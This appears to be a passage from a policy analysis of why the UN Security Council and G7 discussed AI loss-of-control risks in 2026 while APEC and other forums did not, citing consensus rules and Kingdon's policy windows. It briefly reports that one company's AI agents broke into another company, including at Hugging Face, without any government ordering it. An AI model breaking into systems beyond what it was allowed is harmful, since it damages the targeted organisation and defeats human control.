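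France's positions explain why the Security Council and the G7 took up the subject, but not why so many governments were worried about it. The best evidence that France was not the only cause is that other governments reacted without it. Norway, Finland, Canada and 17 others signed the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September, and France did not. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the companies were right that preventing disaster could not be left to them. Several governments evidently moved within a few weeks of one another.

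The same American administration was in office in 2025 and 2026, and its opposition to global governance of AI did not stop the Security Council meeting in New York or the G7's October discussion. Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax on the day the French source announced the Council meeting, but his administration still took part in both discussions. This suggests that American preferences do not fully determine what forums discuss.

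Five of the Council's elected members, including South Korea, left in December 2025, three months after the September debate, and five others replaced them. This change can hardly explain the later September meeting, because a permanent member convened it. The G7's membership did not change.

The Security Council might have held a meeting on AI even if no agent had broken into anything, because national leaders were talking about AI much more in general. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Debate of September 2026, the yearly round of speeches by national leaders at the UN. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

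The count doesn't show how much of the rise came from the incidents. The earlier figure dates from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT launched, and without a figure for 2025 we can't tell how much of the rise happened in the final year. The count also doesn't measure worry, because it includes leaders who asked for cheaper computing power as well as those who warned of extinction. The Council had held AI meetings in each of the previous three years, so more attention alone would explain another general debate, but not why this one dealt with severe risk.

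### Why governments held a briefing

Neither forum's score on the coverage scale changed. The scale counts texts that members adopt, and the Council is not known to have adopted one on 23 September, so it stays at 0 for words and 1 for work. The G7's October text doesn't count because it was a chair's statement. The events of 2026 led governments to discuss loss of control in both forums, but not to agree on a text about it.

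The Council's rules explain much of this. Holding a meeting is a procedural question, so no member can veto it, and presidents can use a general agenda item called "maintenance of international peace and security". The 2024 and 2025 meetings took place under it, according to the United Nations' *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024) and Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A resolution, by contrast, needs nine votes and no veto. A presidential statement, which is weaker, needs the consent of all fifteen members. Bonnafont could not even decide alone to let countries in crisis speak before Council members, because some states objected and he said such changes required consensus.

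At least two permanent members had reasons to reject a text on AI. Russia objected in 2023 to duplicating the General Assembly's talks on autonomous weapons, and said in 2024 that the Council was not an appropriate place to consider AI. In 2026 its delegate accepted that people must keep control of AI, but said that each state should decide how. The United States opposed new international structures. These objections had little in common, but either government could have vetoed a resolution.

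Members had also just been through tense talks on a presidential statement on terrorism, partly because of its language on new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). They were due to adopt the statement, the first on terrorism in five years, on 11 September. The Council has had permanent counter-terrorism bodies since 2001 but has none for AI.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) traces the problem to how the Council works. The Council has no regular source of technical advice on AI. It was also set up to deal with actors it can identify, usually states, but members may disagree about who is responsible for an attack by an AI system. Before it can impose sanctions or authorise force, the Council must find a threat to peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter, and it has barely considered when AI would count as one. The July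 break-in illustrates the difficulty, because one American company's AI agents attacked another company without any government having ordered it.

A special committee on AI would help with some of this, but the permanent members do not agree on creating one. Zeng proposed a working group at the first meeting, in July 2023. According to the same analysis, it is more realistic to use existing tools, such as regular briefings and the expert groups that monitor sanctions.

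Nobody has reported that France wrote a draft, so we can't conclude that a veto killed one. The meeting became public only nine days beforehand, which left little time to negotiate. France may have judged that it couldn't get agreement on a text, or it may have wanted only a public hearing. Either choice fits Kingdon's distinction between attention and decision.

The G7's October statement is a better clue. It presents some points as the members' shared view, including the need for a coordinated approach to risks and incidents. But only "the French G7 presidency" recognised that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are "inherently global". Chairs usually write this way when they can't, or would rather not, speak for everyone. The phrase "inherently global" appeared again three weeks later in the Paris declaration, which the United States did not sign. The United States is the most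 likely source of the reluctance, given its dislike of global governance, though the G7 statement does not identify who held back.

In May, when its subjects were broader, the G7 issued an agreed ministerial declaration. In October, it discussed graver dangers at an online follow-up meeting and produced a chair's statement, which is a weaker kind of document. Underdal's law would predict this, although a meeting of that kind might have ended with a chair's statement whatever the subject. Consensus rules didn't prevent discussion in the Security Council or the G7, but they probably affected the outcome.

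### Forums that carried on as before

The incidents alone do not seem to have been enough to change what forums discuss, since several hosts and chairs knew about them and did little in response.

APEC is the clearest example of a forum that avoided catastrophic AI risk. Its leaders met two months after the Security Council did, but according to China, the host, their consensus was about safe deployment and responsible application. The American and Chinese presidents discussed human control of AI with each other, outside the leaders' meeting.

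Switzerland published its plans for the 2027 summit after the break-in at Hugging Face but still kept to the themes of innovation, well-being and trust. The co-chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue also left loss of control out of the areas of agreement in their September summary. This is weaker evidence, because they were reporting on a meeting held in early July and could hardly add a consensus that it hadn't reached.

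These forums differ in membership and mandate, but none had a chair who wanted to make severe risk the main subject. China was running an economic forum and had a separate channel to Washington. The Swiss had promised a summit for all countries. France, which chaired the Council and the G7, had a proposal from August and a reason to act quickly. Kingdon called people who seize such moments policy entrepreneurs and thought a policy window could close without any result if none was ready, which seems to be what happened in the other forums.

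Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Miliband promised the Council that controlling AI would be central to Britain's programme, and that Britain would seek a single set of global standards for safe development. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, and its leaders usually decide by consensus. Britain will have a willing chair and a year to prepare, which France did not have in September, but the incidents of 2026 will no longer be recent by then.
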